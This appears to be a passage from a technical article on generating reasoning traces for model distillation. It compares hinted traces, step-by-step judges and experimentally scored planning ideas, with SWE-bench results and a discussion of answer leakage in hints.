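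The hints made up 3.5% to 4.6% of the training tokens but accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the student's initial training loss, because the student assigned them low probability. An early "consider x = 12" is also unlikely text, yet students trained on the hinted traces improved. One explanation is that most hints supply a direction that a solver could have thought of, and the teacher still has to do the work that follows. After training on the filtered sets, the student wrote similar prompts to itself in 23% to 31% of proof attempts. The results don't establish that this habit caused the higher scores, since it occurred mostly on problems that the student could nearly solve anyway.

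The experiment also leaves open whether giving the teacher hints takes less compute than sampling it repeatedly. Many of the 1,732 failures were on problems the teacher might have solved with more attempts, and the researchers didn't train a student on the results of repeated sampling.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, give the hint before the attempt instead of during it. Their tasks are bugs in real software projects, which come with a correct fix but no record of the reasoning behind it. The model first tries to fix each bug without a hint. When an attempt fails, DeepSeek-V3 compares the correct fix with a summary of the attempt and writes a hint of about one sentence, such as a reminder to isolate the cause before editing. The model starts again with the hint in its prompt, and tests check its code. The researchers fine-tune the model on the successes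 from both rounds and repeat the cycle.

They also tested a judge that works during generation. At each step of a second attempt, the model proposed several actions, and DeepSeek-V3, which could see the correct fix, chose one. The table shows the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each trained model solved on its first attempt.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-72B (%) | GLM-4.5-Air (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
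| Before this training | 43.0 | 35.2 |
| Unaided successes only | 44.0 | 38.0 |
| Judge chooses each step | 45.8 | 39.4 |
| Expert plan inserted partway through | 45.6 | 38.6 |
| Short hint inserted partway through | 47.2 | 41.0 |
| Short hint at the start | 51.2 | 42.0 |

Using the judge fixed slightly more of the failed attempts than giving hints did, but the model learned less from the resulting traces. Wang and colleagues explain that choosing the best action at every step produces a sequence the model would rarely write by itself, whereas a model given a hint writes the whole attempt in its own way. This is plausible, but the hint also changes what the model writes, and it comes from someone who has seen the answer, so hinted traces are not independent of the answer.

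The researchers conclude that short hints work better than detailed plans. In the table, timing seems to have mattered more for Qwen2.5-72B. Replacing an expert plan with a short hint at the same stage added 1.6 points, and moving that hint to the start added another 4.0. For GLM-4.5-Air, the same two changes added 2.4 and 1.0 points, but with 500 tasks, differences this small could be noise.

### Testing an idea by using it

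A hint written from the answer may look sensible and still be useless to a solver, or it may give the solution away. Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, propose to find out by experiment instead of asking a judge. A model reads a problem with its solution and writes several candidate ideas, each in a detailed and a brief version. A solver then attempts the problem N times with each idea while the solution stays hidden. The theorem prover Lean checks every proof, so no opinion enters the result. If M attempts succeed and their average length is ℓ steps, the idea's usefulness is

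M/N + η/ℓ,

where the constant η sets how much shorter proofs count. An idea loses points if its brief version is not much shorter than its detailed one. The best idea enters the training data, together with a proof that the solver found, if its score passes a threshold. The same model also learns to predict the idea from the problem alone, since it will have no solution to look at later.

The test comes closer than any rubric to measuring what a student needs, but it would reward leaks. For the quadratic, "try 12" would succeed every time and beat "look for factor pairs". The length penalty wouldn't prevent this, because "try 12" is short. Simon and colleagues rely on telling the model to avoid hindsight and suggest only ideas that someone could plausibly follow from the problem. A stronger safeguard would be to measure how likely the model is to propose each idea without seeing the solution,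 much as Cetin and colleagues penalised explanations that a student would not expect.

The proposal also takes a lot of compute. Four candidate ideas with eight attempts each would need 32 proof searches per problem, where a judge might need four short readings. The researchers have written the software but haven't yet tested whether it improves a model.

### Where a judge has most to add

Changing the generation method makes the most sense when a program can check the answer and the teacher sometimes succeeds. The teacher can then produce traces in a few extra attempts without being given the answer, and filtering such traces by verification brought no benefit in the OpenThoughts experiments. Hints extend this approach to harder problems, and a record of who wrote each part of a trace provides some of the information a judge would otherwise have to infer.

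The case for using a judge is stronger when the developer needs reasoning for a particular open-ended reply, such as a doctor's written advice. The teacher can't arrive at that exact reply by itself, and no program can confirm that a hint led to an equally good one. Skeletons help, but the teacher still sees the answer, and the skeleton's plan can leak it. A person or a model still has to read the trace and decide whether a solver could have written it from the question alone.

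A developer can use different methods for different problems in a dataset. In the splicing experiment, the teacher solved 768 of the 2,500 problems without help, so a hindsight judge would have had little to find in those traces. For the 1,362 solved with hints, the judge could focus on the inserted passages and the lines just after them. The teacher couldn't solve the remaining 370 even with the strongest hints. To get traces for those, the developer would have to show the teacher the full solution and have a judge check every result. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, showing the full solution removed most of the exploration from the traces. It may be better to leave out these problems, which make up 15% of the dataset.
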